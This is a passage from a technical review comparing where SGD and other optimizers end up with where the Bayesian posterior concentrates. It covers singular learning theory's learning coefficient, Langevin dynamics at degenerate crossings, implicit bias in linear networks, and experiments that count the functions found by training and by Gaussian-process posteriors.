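Suppose the walker starts in the narrow valley at some x₁ > 0. Noise pushes it sideways and the loss pushes it back, so x₂ settles into a Gaussian distribution proportional to exp(−βx₁⁴x₂²) long before x₁ has changed much. Under this Gaussian the average of βV is 1/2, whatever the value of x₁. The force along the valley is −β ∂V/∂x₁ = −4βV/x₁, which averages to −2/x₁. The walker therefore moves along the valley according to

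dx₁ ≈ −(2/x₁) dt + √2 dB₁

The gradient is zero on the axis, but noise keeps the walker slightly off it, where the loss slopes down towards the crossing. The area under the Gaussian is √(π/β)/x₁². Its negative logarithm, the free energy of the valley's cross-section, is 2 log x₁ plus a constant. The slope of this free energy is 2/x₁, which equals the strength of the pull, so the walker is drifting down the free energy.

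This motion is a Bessel process of dimension −1, and it always reaches the crossing. From a distance of 1, it takes half a unit of time on average, or n/(2η) steps. With n = 10,000 examples and a learning rate of η = 0.1, that is 50,000 steps. Crossing a ridge of height 0.5 at the same temperature takes a time proportional to e⁵⁰⁰⁰.

The same calculation for the wide valley gives a weaker pull toward the crossing, −1/(2x₂), and a Bessel process of dimension 1/2. The walker keeps returning to the crossing, but in the limit of large β it never goes back into the narrow valley. The cross-section of the narrow valley shrinks as β^(−1/2) and that of the wide valley only as β^(−1/4), so the wide valley takes up nearly all the available space when β is large. At finite n the walker can still return to the narrow valley. On the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1, the parts of the narrow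 valley more than half a unit from the crossing hold about 5% of the posterior at n = 10,000 and 0.5% at n = 10⁸.

If k₁ = k₂, the two valleys have the same λ, and the limiting process stops at the crossing. There, λ is no smaller than in the valleys, but the multiplicity is 2.

The forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* accepts that volume clusters at such crossings but doubts that the theory applies to real networks, because it sees no mechanism that would attract SGD to the crossings. Larsson's calculation supplies a mechanism when the noise is equally strong in all directions, but this mechanism disappears without noise. Gradient descent in very small steps conserves x₁²/2 − x₂² in this example, so the starting point alone determines which valley it reaches. About 35% of starting points in the square lead to the narrow valley.

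### The general theorem and its gaps

Larsson's theorem covers every nonnegative analytic loss. He sorts the zero-loss points into strata, each made up of the points that share the same λ and multiplicity m. One stratum is deeper than another if its λ is smaller, or if its λ is the same and its m is larger. To describe the motion he uses the Dirichlet form of the Langevin process,

E(f, g) = ∫ ∇f·∇g exp(−βV) dx

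The values of this integral for all pairs of smooth functions determine the process. For functions that vanish near all deeper strata and whose gradients run along the stratum, Larsson proves that β^λ (log β)^(1−m) E(f, g) converges, as β grows, to a similar integral over the stratum alone. He also proves that this limit defines a continuous random motion on the stratum. The logarithm of the scaling factor, λ log β − (m−1) log log β, equals the volume terms in Watanabe's formula with β in place of n.

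The limiting motion can leave its stratum only by leaving the region under study or by reaching a deeper stratum. This suggests that the walker moves to successively deeper strata until it reaches the deepest one connected to its starting point by zero-loss parameters. A valley elsewhere with lower free energy does not affect its path.

Larsson does not prove that the Langevin process converges to this motion, or that the motions on separate strata join into a single process. In 2022, Li and colleagues proved convergence for smooth valleys with positive curvature across them, but their result excludes crossings.

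Larsson also uses the training loss on a fixed data set, while Watanabe's formula depends on the singularities of the expected loss. A crossing in one need not appear in the other. For example, a model that predicts y = x₁²x₂z from an input z has Larsson's crossing in its expected loss when the true slope is zero. If random errors in the labels make the best-fitting slope 0.01, the training loss is lowest where x₁²x₂ = 0.01, and these points form two smooth curves that never meet.

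The analyticity assumption rules out networks of rectified linear units, and the noise must be equally strong in all directions. Larsson says his methods do not immediately cover noise whose covariance equals the Hessian, a case he considers of particular interest. The restriction on the noise is serious because Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2026) show in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* that the structure of the noise changes the limiting motion along the zero-loss set.

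### SGD in degenerate valleys

Corlouer (2024) ran SGD with ordinary batch noise on landscapes of this kind in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*. The models predict y = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two parameters. The labels are pure noise, so the true slope is zero and the expected loss is Q², up to a scale factor and an additive constant. At a minimum of the loss, the covariance of the batch noise and the Hessian are both proportional to the outer product ∇Q∇Qᵀ, so SGD has no noise where ∇Q is zero.

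| Loss | λ at the competing minima | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)² (w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 at −w₀, 1/4 at w₀ | Almost all runs moved to w₀ |
| (w + w₀)⁴ (w − w₀)⁶ | 1/4 at −w₀, 1/6 at w₀ | No run left −w₀ |
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁² | 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/3 at the origin | Runs drifted slowly towards the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/4 with m = 2 at the origin | Runs stuck along the line |

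As n grows, the posterior concentrates on the second location in every row.

In the first row, SGD agreed with the Bayesian posterior because its steps were too large for the sharp well. Corlouer ran 10,000 trajectories for 500 steps with w₀ = 1.8, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, and the fraction still in the sharp well fell exponentially. The curvature of that well is at least 168, so the learning rate times the curvature is at least 1.68. Gradient descent becomes unstable when this product reaches 2, so a batch with unusually large inputs can push a trajectory out of the well. The escape rate depended mainly on the learning rate and the sharpness of the well, and only slightly on batch size. Escapes also became easier as the wells moved apart, even though the ridge between them grew higher. If the trajectories were diffusing over the ridge, a higher ridge would make escape harder,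 and batch size would matter as much as learning rate.

In the second row, where both wells are degenerate, every run stayed in the basin where it began. More runs ended in the flatter well, but only because its basin is broader. The disagreement with the posterior is fairly mild, because the posterior odds in favour of w₀ grow only as n^(1/12), so a million times more data would roughly triple them.

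The third landscape has no ridge. Its loss away from the origin is close to w₂⁴w₁², which is Larsson's narrow valley with the coordinates renamed. Corlouer started 1,000 runs along the line. Noise moved them off the line, and the slope then moved them in a zigzag towards the origin. After 5,000 steps the runs had not reached the origin, and their distribution did not match the posterior. Corlouer conjectures that the two agree in the limit of infinite time.

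SGD slows down near the crossing at the origin because its noise variance is proportional to the curvature. This gives w₁ the same variance, about η/2B, everywhere along the valley. With the loss written as ½Q², the average pull towards the origin is then ηw₂³/B, whereas under Langevin noise at temperature T it is 2T/w₂. The pull therefore weakens near the crossing for SGD but strengthens for Langevin noise, and each halving of the distance takes SGD four times as many steps as the one before.

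In the fourth landscape, ∇Q is zero on the whole line, so the gradient and the noise vanish there. The runs kept a constant distance from the origin and remained spread along the line. Under Larsson's dynamics the runs would still move, because the noise never vanishes.

This last case shows clearly that SGD cannot move along such a valley. The evidence that the posterior would have ended up elsewhere is much less clear, and weaker than Corlouer presents it. He treats the origin as having a more favourable learning coefficient λ than the line, but λ is 1/4 at both. The posterior favours the origin only because of its multiplicity. With 5,000 examples, a little under two thirds of the posterior mass in the unit disc lies within half a unit of the origin, compared with half if it were spread evenly along the line. Concentrating 90% of the mass within a tenth of a unit of the origin would take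 more than 10⁷⁰ examples.

### Late training as diffusion through a porous medium

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) bases a theory of late training on this kind of slowing. In Brownian motion, the distance from the start grows as √t. Late in training, a network's weights usually move more slowly, with distance growing as t^(1/d_w), where the walk dimension d_w is above 2. Water seeping through soil slows in a similar way because it can move only through the pores.

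In their analogy the pores are the low-loss parameters, and λ is the fractal dimension that describes how much room they leave. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how fast SGD explores that room: the volume it has visited grows as t^(d_s/2). A relation from the physics of porous media then gives

d_w = 2λ/d_s

SGD takes a time of about ξ^(d_w) to cover a distance ξ. Dividing distance squared by time gives the effective diffusion coefficient, D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s). If D is constant within a region, SGD's steady state there is proportional to exp(−L/D). Raising this to the power nD gives the likelihood, exp(−nL), so within the region SGD samples a tempered posterior with a flat prior. The temperature D depends on λ and on how easily SGD can move. Hennick and De Baerdemacker conclude that SGD departs from the posterior by concentrating in the regions it can reach.

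Their derivation replaces SGD's noise matrix, which has a different strength in each direction, with the single number D, and the justification for this step is weak. They start from noise proportional to the Hessian and prove that, for small learning rates and large batches, the matrix comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity, but this happens only because the whole matrix shrinks to zero. The relative strengths of the noise in different directions stay the same, and unequal noise kept SGD from sampling the posterior even in a quadratic well.

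How λ affects the speed of diffusion also depends on the choice of ξ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe diffusion as faster where λ is small. For fixed d_s, the formula gives this result when ξ is above 1 and the opposite when ξ is below 1. Their comparison with the posterior uses ξ = 0.5.

They first checked the slow movement itself. For three small language models trained on children's stories, a straight line fitted to log distance against log time explained 98% of the variance. This supports a power law but is little evidence about λ, because they calculate d_s from the slope of the same line. Their theory also predicts that d_s cannot exceed λ, which means that distance grows no faster than √t.

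### The two-moons test

Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD with the posterior directly on the two-moons data set, whose two classes form interlocking crescents. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 512 points, from 500 random starts, and discarded the runs that did not converge. They clustered the solutions and compared each cluster's share of SGD runs with its share of posterior samples.

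SGD gave one cluster a larger share than the posterior did. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the two sets of shares nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by trying different values and checking how well the theoretical distribution fitted the observed SGD distribution, which makes the match between the two less impressive. A fair test would set ξ on one data set and use the same value on another.

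The comparison approximated the posterior with SGLD, which is related to SGD, the method under test. The SGLD chains started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest estimated λ, where the posterior was expected to concentrate. Each chain drew 1,000 samples at a learning rate of 0.00001. If the posterior has much of its mass in a region that no SGD run found, these chains could easily miss it. The test therefore compares how SGD and SGLD divide their time among solutions that SGD had already reached.

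The theory also assumes that a steady state exists. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that label noise could instead keep probability circulating. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that their wide networks never became stationary at low learning rates.

The theory also does not cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. Training the smallest language model with Adam gave a d_s of 36.6 and a λ of 32.05, which breaks the predicted bound. On MNIST, the final λ correlated strongly with the distance the weights moved under SGD, but not under Adam.

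### Natural gradient descent

Changing the optimizer can also change how degenerate the final solution is. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F:

w ← w − η F⁻¹ ∇L

Natural gradient descent takes long steps in directions where the predictions barely change and short steps where they change quickly. Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, compared it with SGD on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks and estimated λ by SGLD after every pass through the data. Natural gradient descent gave a higher λ than SGD across a range of network sizes. It also gave a higher trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

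Because F is nearly singular at degenerate points, they added a multiple of the identity to it before inverting. With a very large multiple, the method becomes SGD with a rescaled learning rate. As expected, a larger multiple lowered the estimated λ.

In another experiment they trained a network with SGD until its loss and λ had settled, then made two copies and continued one with SGD and the other with natural gradient descent. The natural-gradient copy's λ often rose, while the SGD copy's stayed level or rose more slowly. At a low learning rate the two copies sometimes behaved alike, but raising the rate for natural gradient descent made its λ climb faster and level off higher. To check whether larger steps alone were responsible, they raised SGD's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 at the switch. The loss fell sharply, but λ did not rise. Saghir and colleagues conclude that F⁻¹ steers training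 away from degenerate minima, though the control rules out only larger steps as an alternative explanation.

Both methods used the same data, architecture and loss, so for any prior, every region of parameter space had the same free energy in both runs. A theory that takes only these inputs predicts one typical λ for the trained network, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two optimizers. A rule for SGD might combine the learning rate, batch size and momentum into a single temperature, but natural gradient descent also changes the direction of each step, which a temperature cannot represent.

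However, the result concerns only λ, which is one part of the free energy. With 60,000 images, a loss lower by 0.0018 would offset an extra 10 units of λ, so we would need to compare both loss and λ to tell which optimizer found the region with higher posterior probability.

Theory also leaves open which optimizer should be closer to the posterior. In a quadratic well where the noise covariance equals F, natural gradient descent is the preconditioned method that Mandt and colleagues showed samples the posterior exactly when the learning rate is 2B/n. For n = 60,000 images and batches of B = 128, this rate is about 0.004, not far from the 0.01 that Saghir and colleagues used in several runs. The quadratic theory therefore suggests that natural gradient descent should sample the posterior better than SGD, yet SGD reached more degenerate solutions.

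## Linear networks, where the starting point fixes the result

A linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in sequence, with no nonlinear step between them. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss is not quadratic in the weights. The loss has plateaus, saddle points and surfaces of equally good solutions, yet researchers can often solve for the training path exactly. Without noise, the starting point determines where on such a surface training ends.

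### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

The smallest example has one weight u into a hidden unit and one weight v out of it. The target is y = x and the loss is ½(uv − 1)², which is zero along the curve uv = 1. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, obeys

du/dt = v(1 − uv), dv/dt = u(1 − uv)

Both u² and v² therefore change at the same rate, 2uv(1 − uv), so the difference u² − v² stays constant. A run that starts at (0.1, 2) has a difference of −3.99 and must end near (0.49, 2.06). *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) traces this conservation to a symmetry of the loss, which stays the same when u is multiplied by a factor and v is divided by the same factor. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that linear networks and shallow ReLU networks have no independent conservation laws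 beyond those already in the literature.

The posterior behaves differently. The curvature of the loss across the curve is u² + v², so the posterior's width there is proportional to 1/√(u² + v²). Its density per unit length along the curve is then proportional to

prior / √(u² + v²)

With a standard Gaussian prior and many examples, about 9% of the posterior mass lies at points at least as unbalanced as (0.49, 2.06). Every point on the curve has λ = 1/2, so more data narrows the posterior across the curve but not along it.

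Real gradient descent takes finite steps, and each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g², where η is the learning rate and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product uv. Since g goes to zero as the fit improves, the total effect is small. From (0.1, 2) with a learning rate of 0.1, u² − v² shrinks by only about 1%. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) notes that this change systematically flattens the solution, and the flattest solution on the curve is u = v = 1.

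### A choice between functions

All points on that curve compute the same function, so the mismatch does not affect predictions. In a diagonal linear network it does. Each input i has its own pair of weights, and the network multiplies that input by wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Suppose we fit two such inputs to the single equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, starting with all four weights equal to α, so that w₁ = w₂ = 0. Gradient flow then conserves each product uᵢvᵢ, and the solution is

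w₁ = 2α² sinh z, w₂ = 2α² sinh 2z

where z is the number that makes the equation hold.

| Initial size α | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

Training from large initial parameters leads to (0.4, 0.8), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Training from small ones leads towards (0, 1), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. On the input (1, 0), the first network outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0. The learning coefficient cannot predict which solution training reaches, because λ = 1/2 at every solution of the equation.

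Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved the general result. Among all weights that fit the data, gradient flow selects those that minimize

Σ α² q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q is close to z²/4, and for large z it grows like |z| log |z|. The two limits require very different amounts of data. If only r of d inputs matter, the solution from a small start generalizes well from on the order of r log d examples, while the solution from a large start needs on the order of d.

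Approaching the small-start limit can require a very small α. If the equation is changed to w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 1.1, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is still (0, 1), but training from α = 0.01 now ends near (0.32, 0.71). Getting w₁ below 0.01 requires an α of about 10⁻¹¹. Training also takes longer as α shrinks, because the origin is a saddle point.

Imbalance between the layers can also make a start act as a large one. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) finds that when each wᵢ is a product of two layers' weights, the sum of the two weights' squares at the start controls the transition. A pair such as (0.1, 2) therefore acts as a large start, although its product is only 0.2. Classification is different because the usual losses reach zero only as the weights grow without limit. According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), if training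 continues forever, it reaches the small-start solution from a start of any size.

### Setting the prior equal to the initialization

A Bayesian can reply that these comparisons use the wrong prior, and that the prior should be the distribution of starting points for training. With that prior, the posterior is identical to the distribution of trained solutions if the model is linear in its parameters, the starting point comes from a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, and the labels contain no noise. Gradient flow changes only the directions that the data constrain and leaves the others at their random initial values. Conditioning the prior on the data also fixes the constrained directions and leaves the distribution over the others unchanged.

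The reply fails for the diagonal network if we take it literally. Every start in the table has uᵢ = vᵢ, so it computes w = 0, and a prior confined to such points gives no probability to any network that fits the data. We can instead give each uᵢ and vᵢ an independent Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ and compare σ with α. Each wᵢ is then the product of two independent Gaussian variables, uᵢ − vᵢ and uᵢ + vᵢ, and its prior density falls off roughly as exp(−|wᵢ|/2σ²). For small σ, the posterior therefore favours a small sum of absolute values and concentrates near (0, 1), the point that training approaches from small initial weights.

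So the reply is correct in the limit, but not at a given scale. For w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 1.1 and σ = 0.01, the posterior average of w₁ is about 0.001, while training from α = 0.01 gives 0.32. If the four starting weights are drawn from the prior instead, the trained value of w₁ varies from draw to draw, but its median stays near 0.3.

The mismatch remains because training preserves information about the starting weights that the posterior does not contain. In the two-weight example, suppose u and v have a standard deviation of 0.1 both at the start of training and under the prior. Training enlarges the weights to about 1 but leaves u² − v² at its initial value, which has an average absolute value of 0.013. Under the posterior, that average is 0.16, about twelve times as large.

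### Minibatch noise as a smaller start

With a single example every batch is the same, so SGD and gradient descent coincide in the example above. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied diagonal networks with more examples, though still fewer than weights, and labels that the network can fit exactly. In a continuous-time model, they proved that SGD with a small enough learning rate η very probably ends where gradient flow would have ended from a smaller start:

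α∞ = α exp(−2η cᵢ ∫ L dt)

Here cᵢ is the mean square of input i, and the integral adds up the loss over the whole run. If the loss falls more slowly, α∞ is smaller and the solution is sparser.

They tested this with 40 examples and 100 weights, only five of which were nonzero in the true function. They ran SGD from α = 0.01, calculated α∞ from its losses, and then ran gradient descent from α∞. Both runs converged to the same solution, which predicted new data better than the solution gradient descent reached from α = 0.01. But α∞ depends on the losses during the SGD run, so the formula can identify the solution only after training has finished.

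The effect requires the structure of batch noise. Pesme and colleagues note that noise of equal strength in all directions, as in Langevin dynamics, would not produce it. Batch noise disappears once the network fits every example, so SGD stops at one solution, as in the wide networks of Sadrtdinov and colleagues.

### The law of balance

With noisy labels, each SGD step in the two-weight network still multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g², but g now comes from the batch, and the label noise keeps it from going to zero. Suppose the labels are y = x + noise, where x and the noise both have variance 1, and training uses single-example batches and a learning rate of 0.01. Near the curve, g² averages about 1, so u² − v² shrinks by about 0.01% per step. A run from (0.1, 2) first approaches (0.49, 2.06), then moves along the curve and is close to (0.99, 1.01) after 50,000 steps.

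Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call this the law of balance. A version of it holds whenever multiplying one group of weights by a factor and dividing another by the same factor leaves the loss on every example unchanged. Rectified linear units have this symmetry, and the key and query matrices in a transformer's attention layers often do too. In general, SGD balances the gradient noise in the two groups rather than their sizes. When Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer network of rectified linear units, the noise became balanced, but the sizes of the two layers became only approximately equal. Langevin noise does not have this balancing effect, and without a prior to constrain the weights, it makes u² − v² wander further and further over time.

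The balanced point u = v = 1 is also where the posterior density along the curve is highest under a Gaussian prior, so SGD finds the posterior's peak but does not reproduce its spread. SGD's stationary distribution lies entirely on the line u = v, which has no area, and Ziyin and colleagues conclude that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the posterior is infinite in both directions. They take this as evidence against using SGD to approximate a posterior. However, the divergence compares distributions over parameters, and the posterior's spread along the curve does not change the network's predictions.

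Their exact distribution for the product uv is the better test, because uv determines the predictions. With the data above and the loss (uvx − y)², the distribution peaks at about 1 − 3T, where T is the learning rate divided by the batch size. At T = 0.01 the most likely slope is 0.97 instead of 1. Above T = 1/3, SGD collapses to u = v = 0, which gives a slope of 0, although the posterior for the same data concentrates near a slope of 1 as the number of examples grows. The formula relies on a continuous-time approximation, which is least reliable at such large learning rates.

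### The deep linear staircase

Saxe and colleagues extended the two-weight solution to full matrices. Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The singular value decomposition splits the matrix of input–output correlations into separate patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. If the starting weights line up with these modes and both layers contribute equally, the learned strength a of each mode follows its own equation:

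da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The strength stays close to its starting value a₀ for a long time and then rises quickly to s, reaching half of s at about t = (1/2s) log(s/a₀). Modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 that all start at 10⁻⁶ reach the halfway point at times 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9. The loss falls in steps from 10.5 to 2.5, then to 0.5 and then to 0. On each plateau the weights are near a saddle point, where the network has learned the strongest modes and none of the others. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the limit of small starting weights, where the wait at each saddle grows as the logarithm of one over the initial size and the move to the next saddle takes a fixed time.

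Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that minibatch noise slows these steps without changing their order. For aligned and balanced weights, they derive that each mode's strength settles at exactly the gradient-flow value if there is no label noise. Label noise spreads the strength into a distribution that is approximately exponential in an energy, the form that Langevin dynamics produces. Their experiments agree qualitatively with these results even when the weights are neither aligned nor balanced.

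Strong modes also enter the posterior first as the number of examples grows. If the label noise has variance 1, learning a mode of strength s lowers the loss by s²/2 per example, or ns²/2 nats over n examples. The posterior includes the mode once this gain exceeds the mode's complexity penalty. The number of examples required is roughly proportional to 1/s², whereas the training time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

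This agreement in order depends on the starting point. If the mode of strength 1 starts at 0.1 and the mode of strength 2 at 10⁻⁶, training half-learns the weaker mode at time 1.1 and the stronger one only at 3.6. Correlated inputs can also make training return a weight it has already added to zero. In a two-weight example from *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023), training visits (0, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0, 1.6) before it reaches the minimum.

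### Opposing staircases

Some nonlinear networks also learn in steps, which raises the question of whether the solution becomes more complex, meaning that its λ rises, each time the loss drops. Levine poses this as an open problem for deep linear networks and calls it "opposing staircases". The first obstacle is that the definition of λ assumes a minimum. A saddle has parameters with lower loss next to it, so the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is no more than ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero as ε does.

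Levine suggests, as one candidate, a two-sided exponent based on the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below. For three modes, each with its own pair of weights, this exponent is 1 at all three saddles and 3/2 at the final minimum. It cannot exceed 1 at any saddle, because the loss crosses the saddle's value on a surface with one dimension fewer than the parameter space, and the layer within ε of that value has a volume at least proportional to ε. The exponent therefore cannot keep increasing from saddle to saddle.

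Levine also proposes running Lau and colleagues' estimator along a simulated staircase. At a saddle, however, the samples can move to regions of lower loss. Their average loss may then fall below the starting loss, which would make the estimate negative.

One remedy is to replace the labels with the network's outputs at the saddle, which turns the saddle into a minimum with zero loss. *From Global to Local* (2025) credits Aoyagi with deriving the lowest λ for any function that a deep linear network can represent, though her result does not give λ at every parameter setting that computes a given function. At the saddles of the staircase, the weights not yet in use are all close to zero, and λ takes this lowest value. For a network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, λ is 3.5, 4 and 4.5 at the three saddles. At the final minimum, λ is again 4.5, but the multiplicity falls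 from 2 to 1, which raises the free energy slightly.

By this definition, complexity does increase in the small network. But these values describe a Bayesian learner whose data come from the partially trained network. They do not give the posterior mass near each saddle for the original data, which is needed to compare the posterior with the training plateaus.

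## Functions found by training and by the posterior

For small linear networks, a formula gives the function that training reaches from any given starting weights. Ordinary networks have no such formula, but one can train the same network many thousands of times from random starting weights and count how often training produces each function. Researchers at the University of Oxford compared such counts with the Bayesian posterior, using the distribution of starting weights as the prior.

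### Random weights favour simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) began with an untrained network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 rectified linear units each and one binary output. Seven bits make 128 inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew the network's weights at random up to ten billion times and counted the functions that appeared.

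If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. In fact, some functions came up again and again. Ranked from the most common downwards, the function of rank r had a probability close to

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(89r)

The most common function therefore has a probability of about 1%. If the formula holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, or about 90 nats of free energy. However, ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference.

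All the common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and measured its complexity K(f) with a Lempel–Ziv method, which gives a low value to strings that repeat earlier pieces of themselves. A result from algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly one can describe an object, puts a ceiling on the probability:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

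The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The evidence that random weights favour simple functions comes from the counts. The ceiling alone does not prove it, because a network that computed every function equally often would also stay below the ceiling.

A single unit illustrates how such a preference can arise. Suppose it has seven weights and no constant term, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. It outputs 0 on every input exactly when no weight is positive, which happens in one draw out of 128. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) recount an earlier proof in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that every possible number of 1s among the outputs is equally likely. Only one function outputs no 1s, so it has the full probability of 1/128, while the many functions that output sixty-four 1s divide the same probability among them.

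Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same tendency when they labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images using a convolutional network with random weights. To connect this with training, they assumed that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". Under that assumption, training finds each function about as often as sampling from the posterior does. They called the assumption informal, and the 2020 paper tests it.

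### Why count functions

Two training runs almost never end at the same weights, so researchers cannot count how often training reaches each setting of the weights. They can count functions instead, because different runs do find the same function. Counting functions also ignores differences in the weights that don't affect the predictions, such as the order of the hidden units.

The posterior over functions takes a simple form if the likelihood is 1 for a function that labels the whole training set S correctly and 0 for any other function. For every function that fits,

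P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, and P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all functions that fit. The quantity −log P(f) is then the local free energy of the whole set of parameters that compute f, including all reorderings of the hidden units. The learning coefficient λ does not appear, because P(f) measures the full volume of this set and not how the volume near one minimum shrinks.

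P_SGD(f|S), the probability that training ends at f, depends instead on how many starting points lead to f. These experiments used the same Gaussian for the prior and the initialization, apart from a small difference in the constant terms. They therefore test the Bayesian reply from the section on linear networks, which was to set the prior equal to the initialization.

### The 2020 experiments

Mingard and colleagues turned each data set into a two-class problem. Networks separated even digits from odd ones on MNIST, and one group of clothing items from another on Fashion-MNIST, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images for each task. The other two data sets were film reviews from IMDb (45,000 for training, 50 for testing) and radar measurements of the ionosphere (301 for training, 50 for testing). The researchers trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units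 on the digits, small convolutional networks on the clothing, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time, on the reviews.

Each run started from fresh random weights and continued until the network first labelled every training example correctly. Mingard and colleagues then recorded its labels on the test images as a string of 100 zeros and ones and treated this string as the function. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, such strings. The researchers usually repeated the training between 10,000 and a million times and estimated P_SGD(f|S) as the share of runs that produced the string f.

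For the posterior they used a Gaussian process. In a very wide layer with random weights, each output is a sum of many small independent contributions, so the outputs on any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture fixes its covariance matrix K. If the outputs on the training images must equal the labels y, written as +1 and −1, up to noise of variance σ², then the outputs on the test images are Gaussian too, with

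mean = K_ts (K_ss + σ²I)⁻¹ y

covariance = K_tt − K_ts (K_ss + σ²I)⁻¹ K_st

where s stands for the training images and t for the test images. Mingard and colleagues set σ² to 0.002, drew samples from this distribution, and replaced each output by its sign to get a label string. They could then count strings exactly as they had done for SGD.

These formulas apply to squared loss. Cross-entropy has no exact solution, so they used expectation propagation, which approximates the posterior by a Gaussian. This method gets relative probabilities roughly right but tends to underestimate absolute ones. They corrected for this with a constant factor, which was 3.59 for the digits and 115,000 for the film reviews.

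On MNIST with squared loss, a million samples from SGD and a million from the Gaussian process had 913 functions in common. The two probabilities of each common function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability for both methods. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

The next table gives the share of each side's probability that belongs to functions found in both samples, always with squared loss.

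| Task and optimizer | Share of training runs | Share of posterior samples |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Ionosphere, Adam | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| IMDb reviews, Adadelta | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| MNIST with 20% random training labels, SGD | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The comparison on reviews was limited to 2,200 training runs and 26,000 posterior samples, so part of the missing overlap there is due to chance. The closest match came from a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, where SGD and the Gaussian process both produced the same string, with the same two errors, more than 99% of the time.

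### What the optimizer changes

For the digit network with cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues varied training settings that have no effect on the posterior and measured these average test errors:

| Optimizer | Batch size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
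| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

Quadrupling both the batch size and the learning rate barely changed the error or the probabilities of the most common functions. Smith and Le's noise scale, which depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, predicts this for SGD. But it doesn't explain why the effect of batch size reversed with squared loss, where larger batches gave lower error. Training with Adam for 64 more passes after the network had fitted the training set lowered the error to about 1.7% and moved the function probabilities closer to the posterior's.

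How often training found each function also depended on the optimizer. At a batch size of 128, Adam and Adagrad found nearly the same functions equally often, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed from each other. RMSprop with a batch size of 128 closely resembled Adam with a batch size of 32.

Mingard and colleagues call all these effects second order, because the posterior probabilities of the 10³⁰ strings vary far more than the results do between optimizers. That is fair over the whole range of probabilities, but the effects still matter when choosing an optimizer, because the error differs by a factor of 2.6 between networks with exactly the same posterior. The test set has only 100 images, so the ranking of the optimizers may well change on another one.

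### Does SGD add little?

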